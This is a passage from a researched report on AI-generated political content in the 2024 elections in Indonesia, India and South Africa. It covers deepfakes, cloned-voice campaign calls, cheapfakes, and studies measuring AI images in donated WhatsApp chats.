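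This comparison suggests that a conventional controversy reached more voters than either deepfake, but it is a rough one. Muhtadi and Wihardja classed the nepotism claim as propaganda that was "not necessarily false", so people who believed it may have been right. Interviewers also warned respondents that some of the seven claims were fake, which may have made people more sceptical. A claim that newspapers discuss for months also has more chances to reach someone than a single clip does.

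### Was it "low exposure, low impact"?

Muhtadi and Wihardja present the figures on the two deepfakes under the heading "Low Exposure, Low Impact", but "low exposure" is questionable. Exposure was low compared with the nepotism story but high for a single piece of fabricated media. In an electorate of 204 million, 23.2% is about 47 million people and 18.6% is about 38 million. The Paloh recording had reached an audience of this size within about two and a half weeks.

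Far fewer people will have both encountered a clip during the campaign and believed it. The paper does not report belief separately for those who had already seen each clip. If they believed it at the same rate as everyone else, about 4% of voters, or 8 million people, had encountered the Paloh recording and thought it was real. For the Arabic speech, the same assumption gives about 5%, or 11 million. The true numbers could be much higher or lower. More people believed the Arabic speech than reported having seen it before, so at least a third of those who believed it did not report having seen it.

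Respondents may also have been more suspicious of a video when an interviewer played it and asked whether it really happened than they would have been if a relative had sent it. According to Fulcrum's commentary, 60% to 75% of respondents "could identify" the deepfakes, but the survey shows only that they doubted them. To tell good judgment from general distrust, interviewers would also have needed to play a genuine recording.

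The survey offers little evidence for or against the second half of the phrase, "low impact". The last interviews took place five days before the election, so the survey did not record how anyone voted. The researchers could have checked whether support for Anies fell more among people who had come across the Paloh recording than among those who had not, but the paper reports no such comparison. Even that would have left doubt, because people who come across political videos differ from those who do not, a problem that experiments avoid by deciding at random who sees a clip. Fulcrum's commentary is more careful than the paper's heading and calls the effect on votes "uncertain". Prabowo won by a landslide, so neither clip is likely to have decided who became president.

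### A court limits edited photographs

Indonesia had no binding rules on AI in campaigns when it voted. The communications ministry had issued only advisory guidance, in December 2023. Gugum Ridho Putra, a lawyer who publicly criticised the Suharto video, had asked the Constitutional Court to forbid candidates from presenting heavily manipulated pictures or voices of themselves as authentic. He asked the court to at least require a clear disclosure on campaign materials.

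The court granted part of his request on 2 January 2025. Election law defines campaigning partly in terms of a candidate's "self-image". According to the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Summary of Decision for Case Number 166/PUU-XXI/2023* (2025), photographs used for this purpose must now be original, recent and not "excessively" manipulated with AI. The judges reasoned that misleading pictures could prevent voters from choosing according to their true preferences. The summary does not define excessive editing, so it is unclear whether a candidate could still use a cartoon like Prabowo's.

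The court left rules on voices and disclosure to parliament. Its decision would therefore not have covered the Paloh recording, an audio clip from an unknown source, or the Suharto video, whose subject was not a candidate.

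## What parties and forgers made with AI in India's 2024 election

India's general election ran in seven phases from 19 April to 1 June 2024. Nearly a billion people could vote and 642 million did, according to DGAP, a German foreign policy think tank. Narendra Modi, the BJP prime minister, won a third term. Much of the AI material in the campaign came from the parties, which paid small firms to clone their politicians' faces and voices. Forgers made a few fakes that became famous, but most of the misleading clips that fact-checkers found were made without AI.

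### A cloning workshop in Rajasthan

Divyendra Singh Jadoun, a former student politician from Rajasthan, taught himself to swap faces in videos during the Covid lockdowns and built an Instagram following with film spoofs. By 2024 his company, Polymath Synthetic Media Solutions, had nine people and sold politicians digital clones of themselves. He charged 125,000 rupees (about $1,500) for a digital avatar and 60,000 rupees ($720) for a voice clone, according to Wired's *Indian Voters Are Being Bombarded With Millions of Deepfakes. Political Candidates Approve* (2024). The company had earned $55,000 from five campaigns that season.

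Wired watched Jadoun film Shakti Singh Rathore, a BJP politician who was not running for office but had to win over voters around the city of Ajmer. Rathore spoke in front of a green screen for about 15 minutes, moving only his lips because other movement would interfere with the software. What he said hardly mattered because Jadoun only needed samples. The software could use them to generate videos and calls in which Rathore appeared to address each voter by name. Jadoun and Rathore hoped to reach 300,000 people.

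Simpler fakes took far less work. Jadoun told Shukla (2024), in *The Era of AI-Generated Election Campaigning is Underway in India*, that a face swap used to take seven days. Now it took less than three minutes and cost less than $5, and he needed only one picture of a face and a video to put it in. A Polymath avatar cost about 300 times as much as a basic face swap. Clients were presumably paying for the filming and the tailoring to individual voters, neither of which a forger needs.

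Jadoun said he had received more than 250 messages from people who wanted fakes of their opponents. The requests included recordings of rivals making embarrassing mistakes and explicit images with rivals' faces added, according to Index on Censorship, a free-speech magazine. He told FairPlanet, a news site, that the company refused half its assignments. *Deepfakes Underwhelm As Political Parties Rely On Cheap AI Voice Clones* (Rebelo, 2024) reports that he gave up political projects after the second phase of voting because of what parties were asking for. Jadoun had a commercial interest in seeming scrupulous, but he did not claim that his refusals stopped anyone, and he told Rebelo that parties could make such fakes themselves.

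*India's Experiments With AI in the 2024 Elections* (Gupta and Mathews, 2024) reports that some politicians wanted fake videos of their own candidates so that they could discredit any damaging real footage that came out later. This would have created a liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as an AI fake.

Estimates of the whole market are rough. Shukla put party spending on AI campaign material at more than $50 million, while Wired described authorised clones alone as a $60 million business opportunity. Both figures are less than 0.5% of the $16 billion that the Center for Media Studies, an Indian non-profit, expected the election to cost.

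### Greetings, phone calls and dead leaders

Campaigns sent some of this material over WhatsApp. BJP volunteers in Rajasthan received videos in which a party leader, with a cloned voice and matching lip movements, greeted each of them by name. The BJP had tried something simpler in 2020, with a 44-second video that showed the Delhi politician Manoj Tiwari campaigning in English and Haryanvi, languages he does not speak. It went to 5,800 WhatsApp groups with no mention of AI, though that figure does not show how many people watched it.

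Telephone calls are better documented. One of India's largest business messaging operators told Wired that campaigns made more than 50 million calls with cloned voices in the two months before voting began. Another company, iToConnect, reported making 25 million in two weeks in the southern states of Telangana and Andhra Pradesh. Both figures come from sellers and count calls made, including any that people ignored or cut short. One selling point was that the calls could reach people who did not use WhatsApp.

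AI calls were also cheap. An iToConnect executive said they cost about half a rupee each, compared with about 4 rupees for a call from a human. At that price, 25 million AI calls would cost about $150,000. Ordinary recorded messages were cheaper still, but they could not greet people by name, and one provider said that listeners stayed on the line longer for the AI version. Before the 2025 state election in Bihar, a consultant told BOOM that the price of a WhatsApp message had fallen from 80 paise (0.8 rupees) to 6 paise.

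Most of the AI calls were one-way, but Jadoun also built a version that could hold a conversation. It turned the voter's speech into text, had a language model write a reply and read the reply out in the politician's voice. He warned Shukla that such calls were "a hundred times more dangerous than deepfakes". When Wired saw the system in April 2024, however, it paused for too long, invented facts and repeated one phrase regardless of the question. In a call to a real voter, it spoke so loudly that it seemed to be screaming.

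AI also helped politicians who could not speak to voters directly. Modi used Bhashini, a government translation tool, to turn a Hindi speech into Tamil as he gave it. In March, members of the Aam Aadmi Party (AAP), which governed Delhi, used a clone of their leader Arvind Kejriwal's voice to read a message he had supposedly written in custody. Imran Khan's party had done much the same in Pakistan three months earlier.

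Other campaigns used AI to imitate people who had died. In February the AIADMK, a party in Tamil Nadu, posted a one-minute audio clip on X in which the cloned voice of its former leader J. Jayalalithaa, who died in 2016, asked people to support her successor. A company also used her cloned voice in phone calls to voters, with permission from the party but not from her family. At a youth conference, a rival party showed an AI video of its own late leader, M. Karunanidhi. In Kanyakumari, at India's southern tip, the Congress candidate Vijay Vasanth's team used WhatsApp and Instagram to share a two-minute AI video of his dead father calling Vasanth his "rightful heir".

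These clones are deepfakes, like Indonesia's Suharto video, even when a son or a party commissioned them. Few viewers can have thought Vasanth's father was alive, since he describes his own death from Covid in the video. But the video showed him saying things he never said, and used voters' affection for him to support a candidate he could no longer assess.

### Is an authorised clone a deception?

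India has 22 official languages, and a parliamentary candidate cannot visit every village. Gupta and Mathews count translated speeches and personalised messages among AI's benefits because they give more people access to information and politicians. Consultants told Wired that rural voters felt important when someone in high office called.

During state elections in 2023, iToConnect made 20 million AI calls in Telugu for 15 politicians. Some voters later came to party offices, delighted that the candidate had phoned and knew their name. Their delight seems to have depended on a misunderstanding, since neither they nor the confused party workers who met them knew that the voice was an AI. Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights organisation Witness, told Wired, "Delightingly deceiving voters doesn't excuse the deception."

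Translation and personal greetings raise different problems. A translated speech gives voters what the politician said, so the worst mistake they are likely to make is thinking he speaks their language. A greeting by name suggests that he knows who they are and took the time to call. Vasanth's team went further and made AI video calls that looked as if he were speaking live. If voters support a candidate partly because he seems to care about them personally, such messages mislead them about something that matters to their choice.

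Campaigns have long sent letters with the recipient's name printed at the top, and few people now mistake those for personal attention. Gregory accepts that familiarity with a technology matters, so the same AI-generated call may mislead fewer people in later elections. Disclosing that the call is AI-generated would solve the problem sooner, but it would also spoil the effect the campaigns were paying for.

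Personalisation also raises a privacy problem that disclosure would not solve. Rathore showed Wired a BJP app listing thousands of local people who had benefited from government schemes. He said it came "from the party". A campaign with such a list could use an AI clone of a politician to remind people of their own pension or free gas cylinder.

There is little evidence that any of this won votes. The claim that voters were delighted comes from a company that sells the calls. A proper test would have compared people who received a call with similar people who did not.

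### The Bollywood fakes

In the week before voting began, three videos appeared to show film stars endorsing Congress, the main opposition party. Two featured Aamir Khan, and forgers had made both from 2014 promotional clips for his television show.

In one of the originals, Khan said every Indian was entitled to 10 million rupees and told viewers to tune in on Sunday. The forger changed the sum to 1.5 million and replaced the invitation with a warning about false promises, according to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster. The new sum was a reference to money that Modi had supposedly promised every citizen in 2013, while campaigning for the 2014 election. In the second original, Khan held up five fingers because the show would run for five Sundays. Fact-checkers at Alt News (2024) found that the forger had made the gesture refer to the five-part Congress manifesto.

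The third video altered an interview that the actor Ranveer Singh gave in Varanasi on 14 April. In the original, Singh praised Modi for celebrating India's "rich cultural heritage". In the fake, he appears to say that Modi wanted to celebrate "our sad lives, our fear, our unemployment and inflation", as translated in *Video Of Ranveer Singh Criticising PM Modi Is A Deepfake* (Das, 2024). A detection company found that the footage was real but the voice was cloned.

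The videos were poorly made, and fact-checkers noticed that the lips and words did not always match. Analysts quoted by Newschecker (2024), another fact-checking site, thought the maker of one Khan video had swapped the soundtrack without trying to synchronise it.

Congress politicians and supporters shared the videos under their own names. Sujata Paul, a party spokesperson with 16,000 followers on X, posted the Singh video on 17 April. Three days later it had 438,000 views, according to *Deepfakes of Bollywood stars spark worries of AI meddling in India election*, a Reuters report by Kalra, Vengattil and Pandya. X had marked the video as manipulated, but Paul did not want to delete it and said she had taken the man for a lookalike. Kalra and colleagues counted more than half a million views for the Khan and Singh fakes together, so her post accounted for most of those views. Even if every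 view came from a different voter, half a million views would represent about 0.05% of the electorate.

Khan's office complained to the police in Mumbai, who opened a case on 17 April against an unnamed person for impersonation and cheating. Six days later, after Singh's father complained, the state's cyber police opened a case against Paul's X account for sharing the video, according to the Indian news agency PTI (2024). Reuters could not establish who had made any of the fakes. By September there was still no official news of either case, according to Gupta and Mathews.

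The evidence that these videos circulated on WhatsApp is thin. Alt News received requests through its WhatsApp helpline to check the second Khan video, but the senders may have seen it on Facebook. Digital Narratives, a site at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, reported that the videos drew millions of views across Facebook, X, Instagram and WhatsApp. WhatsApp cannot supply view counts for private chats, so the WhatsApp part of that claim can only be a guess.

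### An edited speech and a false label

A fake recording of Amit Shah, the home minister, probably caused more trouble for Congress. India reserves places in education and government jobs for historically disadvantaged castes and tribes. At a rally in Telangana on 23 April, Shah promised to abolish quotas for Muslims in the state. Someone edited his speech so that he seemed to want to abolish all quotas, which would have alarmed many lower-caste voters.

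Fact-checkers found that whoever edited the Amit Shah video had used old footage and basic editing tools, according to Context's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* (2024). Yet OECD's *Delhi court grants bail in Amit Shah deepfake video case* (2024), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, calls the clip an "AI-generated deepfake". A count of the election's AI fakes based on that database would have wrongly included this clip, one of the election's best-known cheapfakes.

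The spread of the Shah clip on WhatsApp is also better documented than that of the film-star fakes. Police in Hyderabad arrested five people who worked on social media for Congress in Telangana, and said one of the five had received the clip on WhatsApp and uploaded it to the state party's X account, Greater Kashmir reported. In Delhi, police arrested another Congress member mainly because he administered the WhatsApp group in which the clip had allegedly first appeared. The judge who granted him bail noted that nobody accused him of posting it, according to PTI. These are police allegations in a politically charged case in which Shah's own ministry was one of the complainants, but they describe a specific route from a WhatsApp group to a public post.

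Misleading people about Mallikarjun Kharge, the Congress president, took even less effort. Someone falsely described real footage of him so that he seemed to say the party would take Hindus' wealth and give it to Muslims.

| Item | How someone made it | Documented reach | Evidence from WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aamir Khan (two videos) | Cloned voice over 2014 promotional clips | More than 500,000 views, including those of the Singh video | Requests to a fact-checkers' helpline |
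| Ranveer Singh | Cloned voice over part of a real interview | 438,000 views for one post on X | No specific evidence |
| Amit Shah | Real speech, edited | Hundreds of social media users shared it | Police accounts of a WhatsApp group and a forwarded copy |
| Mallikarjun Kharge | Real footage, falsely described | 43,000 views on X | No specific evidence |

Cheapfakes were not much cheaper to make than AI fakes. Jadoun said that less than $5 would buy clones of ten people's voices, and some websites made them for free. Cheapfakes had the advantage of using a politician's real voice and face.

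These figures also don't show that cheapfakes reached more people per clip. The Singh post had ten times as many views as the Kharge post, but those are only two posts, and fact-checkers and reporters pay most attention to clips that are already popular. Cheapfakes were, however, more numerous. Google's Project Shakti, a fact-checking collaboration, found that only 2% of the stories it reviewed concerned deepfakes or other AI-generated content.

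Pratik Sinha of Alt News thought cheapfakes were also more convincing. He told Context that people recognise a video of a dead leader speaking as propaganda but are more likely to believe a video with a false label. He may be right about most viewers, though one in seven Indonesians in the ISEAS survey thought Suharto's speech was authentic.

### What practitioners expected and what they saw

Forecasts had led specialists to expect far more deepfakes. Mayank Vatsa's department at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, which built a detection tool called Itisaar, prepared to process between 50,000 and 100,000 during the election. It processed about 800 to 1,000 in three months, he told Rebelo. That count includes only what people submitted, so it would exclude fakes that stayed in private chats.

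*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar surprise among interviewees in Taiwan and India. The 37 Indian participants included consultants and influencers who made political content, as well as journalists and fact-checkers who investigated it. The journalists and fact-checkers had expected AI to be used mainly to deceive voters about candidates. Nilesh Christopher, a technology reporter, said its two uses had instead been voter outreach and political memes.

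To describe what they saw, Daepp and colleagues sort AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI is obvious and whether the portrayal is flattering:

- "Soft fakes" are obvious and flattering, such as a cloned candidate singing.
- "Auth fakes" are flattering portrayals that hide the use of AI but have the politician's permission, such as a dubbed speech.
- "Deep roasts" are obvious and hostile. Congress made one in February by putting Modi's face and cloned voice into a music video about a thief.
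- "Deepfakes", in their narrow sense, are hostile and hide the use of AI.

A count of "AI fakes" can be misleading because most of the categories in this scheme do not depend on fooling anyone about what a politician did. One consultant said he deliberately made an image "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was AI and still take in the message. But the scheme has no obvious place for flattering fakes made without permission, such as the cloned Jayalalithaa and the video of Prabowo speaking Arabic. The film-star videos also fit badly, because they attacked Modi with invented endorsements from people who were not candidates.

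Vatsa attributed the scarcity of hostile deepfakes to the technology, which in 2024 could not easily produce speech in Hindi or other local languages with perfectly matched lips. That can be only part of the reason, since crude Hindi voice clones were easy to make and the Singh video spread despite its poor synchronisation.

Daepp and colleagues put more weight on the fear of arrest and of losing clients. Jadoun, for instance, was suspected in November 2023 of making a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna. He had not made it, but afterwards he put visible AI labels on his work. Fact-checkers also saw less use of ElevenLabs' voice-cloning tool after it began charging a dollar a month, apparently because paying revealed the user's identity.

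Daepp and colleagues' evidence is strongest for people with reputations and businesses to protect. People who make anonymous fakes have reason to decline interviews, and consultants who agree to them have reason to describe themselves as careful. The researchers expect legal and reputational risks to do little to restrain anonymous or foreign operators. Just before Delhi voted on 25 May, for example, an unattributed recording used cloned voices to fake a phone call between a politician and a YouTuber critical of the BJP. One post of the recording on X had more than 91,600 views.

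## How much AI content reached ordinary WhatsApp groups in India

Fact-checkers and consultants saw few hostile deepfakes in India's 2024 election, but they could judge only by what people sent them or asked them to make. Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University and Simon Chauchard of University Carlos III Madrid instead asked WhatsApp users in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, to donate messages from their groups, then measured how much of the material was AI-generated.

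### The first count

*How prevalent is AI misinformation?* (Garimella and Chauchard, *Nature*, June 2024) presented the first results from a collection of roughly two million messages from about 500 people. Garimella and Chauchard manually reviewed 1,858 messages that WhatsApp had tagged "forwarded many times". According to Gupta and Mathews, about 1% of these contained AI-generated content, which would be about 19 messages.

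*Generative AI and Political Discourse*, an earlier draft by Garimella, reports fewer than a dozen AI-made items among more than 2,000 viral items from about 400 users between August and October 2023. Some of these misled people. Users shared pictures of a futuristic railway station as if it were the new one in Ayodhya, a Hindu pilgrimage town, and someone had made one into a video with music. Another image purported to show Israeli troops in Gaza. In one video, a muscular Hindu monk with animated lips railed against Muslims. There were also pictures of brawny gods, a meme mocking Gandhi's non-violence, soft pornography and inspirational clips. None of Garimella's examples was a fake statement by a candidate.

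A hand count depends on people noticing that something is artificial. Garimella found no AI-written text but conceded that it might be hard to recognise. Counting only tagged messages also leaves out copies that lost the tag and anything that spread without a long chain of forwards.

Even so, an AI share of 1% is small compared with the share of ordinary misinformation in similar groups. In *Deciphering Viral Trends in WhatsApp*, Garimella, Nayak and colleagues (2024) studied a village of about 9,000 people in the state of Jharkhand. Thirty-one men donated data from 164 groups, containing 53,389 messages. One of the researchers, a professional fact-checker from the village, examined all 604 messages tagged "forwarded many times" between 21 June and 20 August 2023. He classed 158 of them (26%) as misinformation, whereas an AI share of 1% would be about six messages.

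Little fact-checking reached the village's groups. Professional fact-checkers had already debunked 60 of the 158 false items, yet group members corrected only one. Those 60 items were 38% of the misinformation but only 10% of the viral content. Garimella later told Context that 40% of viral content had already been fact-checked, but the village data support roughly that figure only for misinformation.

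The donors were mostly young, and none was Muslim, although Muslims made up about 30% of the village. The 26% figure is therefore a rough guide to what circulated elsewhere, but it would have to be very far off for AI content to be as common as ordinary misinformation.

### How users donated their chats

Garimella and Chauchard (2024) explain in *WhatsApp Explorer* how their tool collects donated WhatsApp messages. A field worker visits someone, describes the study and hands over a flyer with a hotline number. If the person agrees, they scan a QR code to link their WhatsApp account to the tool, much as they would to a laptop. The tool can then read messages despite end-to-end encryption because it is connected as one of the user's own devices.

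The field worker's screen then lists the person's groups. One-to-one chats do not appear, and the person can donate only groups with at least four members and at least 15 messages in the previous two weeks. They can untick any group they want to keep private. The tool copies messages from the past two months and, with permission, the next two. The field worker never sees the messages. The donor later receives a reward such as phone credit.

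Nobody asks the other members of a group for consent, so the researchers rely on anonymisation to protect them. Software removes names, phone numbers and email addresses from text before storing it. Software on the researchers' servers blurs faces and car number plates in pictures, and the team then deletes the originals. Pictures that appear in at least five groups may stay unblurred, because anything shared so widely is unlikely to be private.

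This protection might make some fakes harder to find. If a false photograph of a politician appeared in only two or three donated groups, the software would probably blur the face, which might hide the politician's identity and any sign that AI had made the image.

In August 2023 the researchers approached randomly chosen people in one district of Uttar Pradesh, and fewer than 15% donated. More than half of those approached could not have donated because they had no smartphone, had no mobile data, or barely used WhatsApp. Young men were almost three times as likely to donate as people overall.

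The researchers then tried quotas, hiring many recruiters across a district and asking each to find a few donors near home with a set mix of backgrounds. In a September 2023 pilot, this produced 379 donors and 1,094 groups. Donors shared the vast majority of their eligible groups, which is reassuring because they could have withheld embarrassing ones. But eligible groups were a small part of their WhatsApp use. The average donor had about 16 groups and 140 one-to-one conversations, and donated about three groups.

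### Searching 2.1 million images

*The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections* (Chauchard and Garimella, 2026) used the tool on a much larger scale during the election. According to a summary in the online research notes of the media scholar Fabio Giglietto, 3,547 people in nine districts of Uttar Pradesh donated data from about 6,500 groups. These contained 5.5 million messages from March to July 2024, including 2.1 million images. In the summary, anonymisation takes place on the donor's device, whereas the tool's designers say it happens during upload and on their servers.

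Because 2.1 million images were too many to inspect by eye, Chauchard and Garimella drew a random 10%, about 210,000 images, and narrowed them down in three steps. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, screened the sample for images that might be AI-made. OpenAI's GPT-4o then checked those images. Finally, human experts reviewed the 3,158 images that the models had flagged.

The study detected AI-generated content in 0.7% of the images, or about 1,470. Because AI images were so scarce, people had to make the final decision. A filter that wrongly flagged one in 20 ordinary images would raise more than 10,000 false alarms in a sample of this size, several times the number of real AI images. Even after two models had agreed, the experts seem to have rejected more than half of the images they saw.

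### Correcting for the images the filter missed

The experts could remove false alarms but could not recover AI images that the first filter had already discarded. To work out how many the filter had missed, the researchers estimated its recall, the share of AI-made images it finds. They tested it on a separate set of images of known origin and audited images it had discarded from the donated chats.

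The correction itself is a division:

true prevalence = detected prevalence ÷ recall

Chauchard and Garimella's corrected estimate is about 1.1%. Since 0.7 divided by 1.1 is 0.64, the filter must have caught about 64 of every 100 AI images. In the tests, however, its recall varied greatly by image generator. It was 0.98 for Stable Diffusion XL but only 0.49 for FLUX.1, one of the most photorealistic.

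| Recall | Prevalence this implies | AI images in the sample of 210,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, as for Stable Diffusion XL | 0.7% | 1,500 |
| 0.64, implied by the study's estimate | 1.1% | 2,300 |
| 0.49, as for FLUX.1 | 1.4% | 3,000 |
| 0.14, a hypothetical failure | 5% | 10,500 |

If every AI image in the chats had been as hard to detect as those made by FLUX.1, estimated prevalence would rise only from 1.1% to 1.4%. For it to reach 5%, the filter would have had to miss about 86 of every 100 AI images. FLUX.1 came out in August 2024, after the collection had ended, so it cannot have made any of these images, but other realistic generators existed.

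The study's 95% interval runs from 0.9% to 1.8%, which corresponds to a recall between 0.78 and 0.39. Almost all of that width must come from uncertainty about recall, because the random sample was large. With 210,000 images, sampling error would shift the 0.7% figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point if each image were an independent draw.

The correction covers only the first filter. GPT-4o and the experts could also have wrongly rejected some AI images, so the 1.1% is best treated as a lower bound. If each had kept 90% of the AI images that reached them, the estimate would rise to about 1.4%. The first count in Nature had no such correction because nobody had measured how many AI items its human coders missed.

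### Greetings, gods and a few politicians

Chauchard and Garimella call 67% of the AI images "phatic", meaning that people sent them to keep in touch rather than to convey information. They included good morning wishes and pictures of gods. Another 23% were art or entertainment. Only 3.7% were explicitly political, and about 1% contained hate speech.

After correction, 1.1% of images were AI-generated, and 3.7% of those were explicitly political. That is about one explicitly political AI image in every 2,500 images, or roughly one for every four donors over the whole collection period. Misinformation was also rare, and usually consisted of pseudoscientific health claims or idealised pictures of infrastructure, like the imaginary railway station of 2023.

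These shares cover only the AI images that the researchers found. The ones they missed were probably more realistic on average and could include a larger share of deceptive pictures. The filter detected about 54 political AI images in the sample. Even if it had caught only one in ten, the total would have been about 540, or one in every 400 images, so political AI images would still have been uncommon.

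A broader definition of "political" could change the count of political AI images more. Garimella's draft describes AI images of muscular gods and Hindu men that project Hindu strength, a theme Hindu nationalist organisations used in propaganda long before AI. A coder might reasonably class such an image as devotional, though it could also have a political effect. In the 2024 data, religious, Hindu nationalist and BJP groups had about twice the share of AI images that their share of the groups would predict.

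Partisan images made up 3.1% of the detected AI images, or about 45 pictures, and 84% of those favoured the BJP. The sample is too small to estimate the BJP's share precisely, but a pro-BJP lean is plausible because pro-BJP material was also common among the viral messages in the Jharkhand village.

AI images were less likely than other images to carry the "forwarded many times" tag. Chauchard and Garimella suggest that the images' synthetic look put people off. A simpler explanation is that many of the AI images were greetings, which people rarely forward far. In another sample from Uttar Pradesh, 0.7% of greeting images carried the tag, compared with 1.4% of political images. Researchers would have to compare AI greetings with ordinary greetings to separate the two explanations.

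Chauchard and Garimella also attribute the small number of deceptive AI images to cost, technical difficulty and the persuasive power of cheapfakes. Counting images cannot test these explanations, and the cost explanation is weak because a crude fake was already very cheap to make in 2024. Garimella's earlier argument about distribution is more convincing. The BJP already had people to write political messages and a network of WhatsApp groups to spread them, so cheaper production helped it little.

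### What a count of images leaves out

The 1.1% estimate does not cover video or audio. *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper by Nemani and Garimella, shows why this is a large gap. In that study, 3,127 donors from about 100 locations in Uttar Pradesh shared data from 4,818 groups, with over 5.5 million messages, from April to September 2024. This study and the one behind the 1.1% estimate probably draw on much of the same donated material, but their samples and dates differ.

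Nemani and Garimella analysed every message tagged "forwarded many times" and 5% of the rest, 273,913 messages in all. AI models described each picture and video in words, and another model sorted the descriptions by topic. About 65% of the political content was images or video rather than text. The tag appeared on 10.3% of political videos, about seven times the rate for political images. In the Jharkhand village, videos made up 3% of all messages but more than half of the viral ones.

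Fact-checkers' records suggest that AI fakes in this election used synthetic audio more often than synthetic visuals. BOOM found AI-generated content in 12 of its 258 election fact-checks, and nine of the 12 were voice clones. One made the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi appear to resign from his party. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, an Indian group that examines suspected AI fakes, also saw more videos with synthetic audio than deepfakes, according to the World Economic Forum (2024). The 1.1% figure does not depend on how many groups received each item, so it would be the same even if someone had sent the fake Ranveer Singh video to every donated group.

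Researchers could in principle count AI-generated videos in the same way, but detecting AI content does not show whether it misleads anyone. Nemani and Garimella tested whether models could identify misleading content. They recruited 40 people from the donors' areas to label 16,379 messages, with at least three people judging each one, and compared the models' answers with the majority view.

The models' F1 scores were 0.67 for recognising political content but only 0.26 for recognising false or misleading claims. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that really belong in the category) with recall (the share of items in the category that get flagged), and a perfect score is 1. A tool would score 0.26 if, for example, it missed about three in four misleading messages and about three in four of its warnings were wrong.

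One problem was the scarcity of misleading messages, and correcting for this statistically raised the score to 0.54. Rewording the instructions to the models did not help. The people labelling the messages also often disagreed, scoring between 0.3 and 0.5 for most categories on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some regarded messages as routine that the researchers considered plainly false or hateful.

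Viral messages were consistently easier for the models to classify than other messages, perhaps because they are blunter. A detector tested only on viral fakes would therefore seem more accurate than it would be in an ordinary family group.

### How fact-checkers' figures compare

Project Shakti, the Google-funded collaboration that attributed 2% of the stories it reviewed to AI, was one of the largest fact-checking efforts of its kind. More than 300 journalists from at least 50 newsrooms took part, according to the Forum on Information and Democracy (2024). GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that the Indian organisation DataLEADS led the project with an alliance of fact-checkers. Members distributed over 6,000 debunks across languages and states, according to The Quint's *Fact-Checking Election Misinformation & the ‘Shakti’ of Collaboration*.

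The 2% and the 1.1% from donated chats measure different things, so one does not confirm the other. Project Shakti's 2% is a share of the stories that fact-checkers chose to examine, while Chauchard and Garimella's 1.1% is a share of all images, most of which no fact-checker would look at. A large increase in AI-made birthday cards, for example, would raise the 1.1% without affecting the 2%.

A fairer comparison would use AI's share of the misinformation in people's chats, and the first count gives a rough upper limit for that share. If 26% of its 1,858 viral messages were misinformation, as in the Jharkhand village, that would be about 480 messages. Even if all of the roughly 19 AI items were misleading, they would make up only about 4% of the misinformation, and some probably misled nobody. That limit is consistent with Project Shakti's 2% and close to BOOM's 12 in 258, or 4.7%.

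AI content made up a low single-digit percentage of both fact-checkers' files and donated chats. Because the two sources miss different things, AI is unlikely to have produced a large part of the election's misinformation.

### How far the result reaches

The donated chats come only from Uttar Pradesh, a mostly Hindi-speaking state of more than 220 million people. Several of the AI campaigns described earlier took place in other states, including the recreations of dead leaders in Tamil Nadu and the phone calls using cloned voices in Telangana and Andhra Pradesh. Parties might have sent far more AI material over WhatsApp in those states, and the donated chats would not show it.

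Nemani and Garimella warn that people who are comfortable with technology may be more likely to donate their data. If these people receive more AI images than others, the estimate is too high. Refusals by people with extreme content could instead make it too low.

The choice of groups also affects the result. Only about 10% of the groups in Nemani and Garimella's sample were explicitly political. That suits a study of ordinary use but might miss groups where fakes are concentrated. In *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa's 2024 Elections*, Gondwe (2025) studied politically active groups and described deepfakes as playing a larger role in spreading falsehoods.

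Political groups are not always worse, however. *What Circulates on Partisan WhatsApp in India*, an earlier study by Chauchard and Garimella, found surprisingly little misinformation or hate speech in about 40,000 hand-coded images from 533 groups run by party workers in Uttar Pradesh. Most of the content was about routine party activities. In the Jharkhand village, caste groups produced 8% of all messages but contained 45% of the viral ones, so a study that joined only openly political groups would have missed much of what people there were forwarding.

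The prevalence estimate also reflects the tools available in early 2024. Alt News' *Year in review* describes 2025 as the year when Indian fact-checkers had to confront AI-generated misinformation directly. Image generators have also become a consumer product. A report on AI-generated hate imagery in India by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2025) cites a survey suggesting that about 22 million Indians use AI tools to create or improve pictures. Much of this use is harmless, as it was in the donated chats, but the 1.1% estimate can't safely be applied to a later election.

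AI images could have done harm even if their average prevalence was low. A video that incites hatred of Muslims can be dangerous in a single town, even if it makes up a negligible share of the state's messages. A random sample can also easily miss a particular fake. Suppose one in every thousand groups received a false picture, and it appeared only once in each of those groups. Six or seven of the 6,500 donated groups would probably contain it, but a 10% sample of their images would include fewer than one copy on average and would have about an even chance of including none. A picture announcing a candidate's withdrawal in one constituency on the eve of polling could deceive thousands of voters without appearing in the sample.

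## AI video in political WhatsApp groups in South Africa's May 2024 election

South Africa voted on 29 May 2024, and the African National Congress (ANC), in power since the end of apartheid in 1994, won only 40% of the vote and lost its parliamentary majority for the first time. The prevalence estimate from donated Indian chats covered AI images but not videos. Gondwe tracked AI videos in South African political groups on WhatsApp. His study offers a rare view of how such videos spread and how group members treated them, but it cannot show how common they were.

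### Biden, Trump and Eminem

The best-known AI fakes of the campaign showed three Americans. In one, Joe Biden, then the US president, threatens to impose sanctions and "declare South Africa an enemy state" if the ANC wins. In another, Donald Trump, then out of office, urges people to vote for uMkhonto weSizwe (MK), a new party backed by South Africa's former president Jacob Zuma. In the third, the rapper Eminem denounces the ANC and supports the Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF), a radical left-wing party led by Julius Malema.

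Alexander (2024), in *Trump backs South Africa's uMkhonto weSizwe Party?*, used a reverse image search to trace the Trump footage to a 2017 NBC interview. Trump's lips did not match the words. Alexander thought the forger had probably used Parrot AI, a "celebrity voice generator". The speech was also hard to make out. Alexander transcribed one phrase as "new backed party", while Van Damme, in *Disinformation, governance and the South African election*, heard "new black party".

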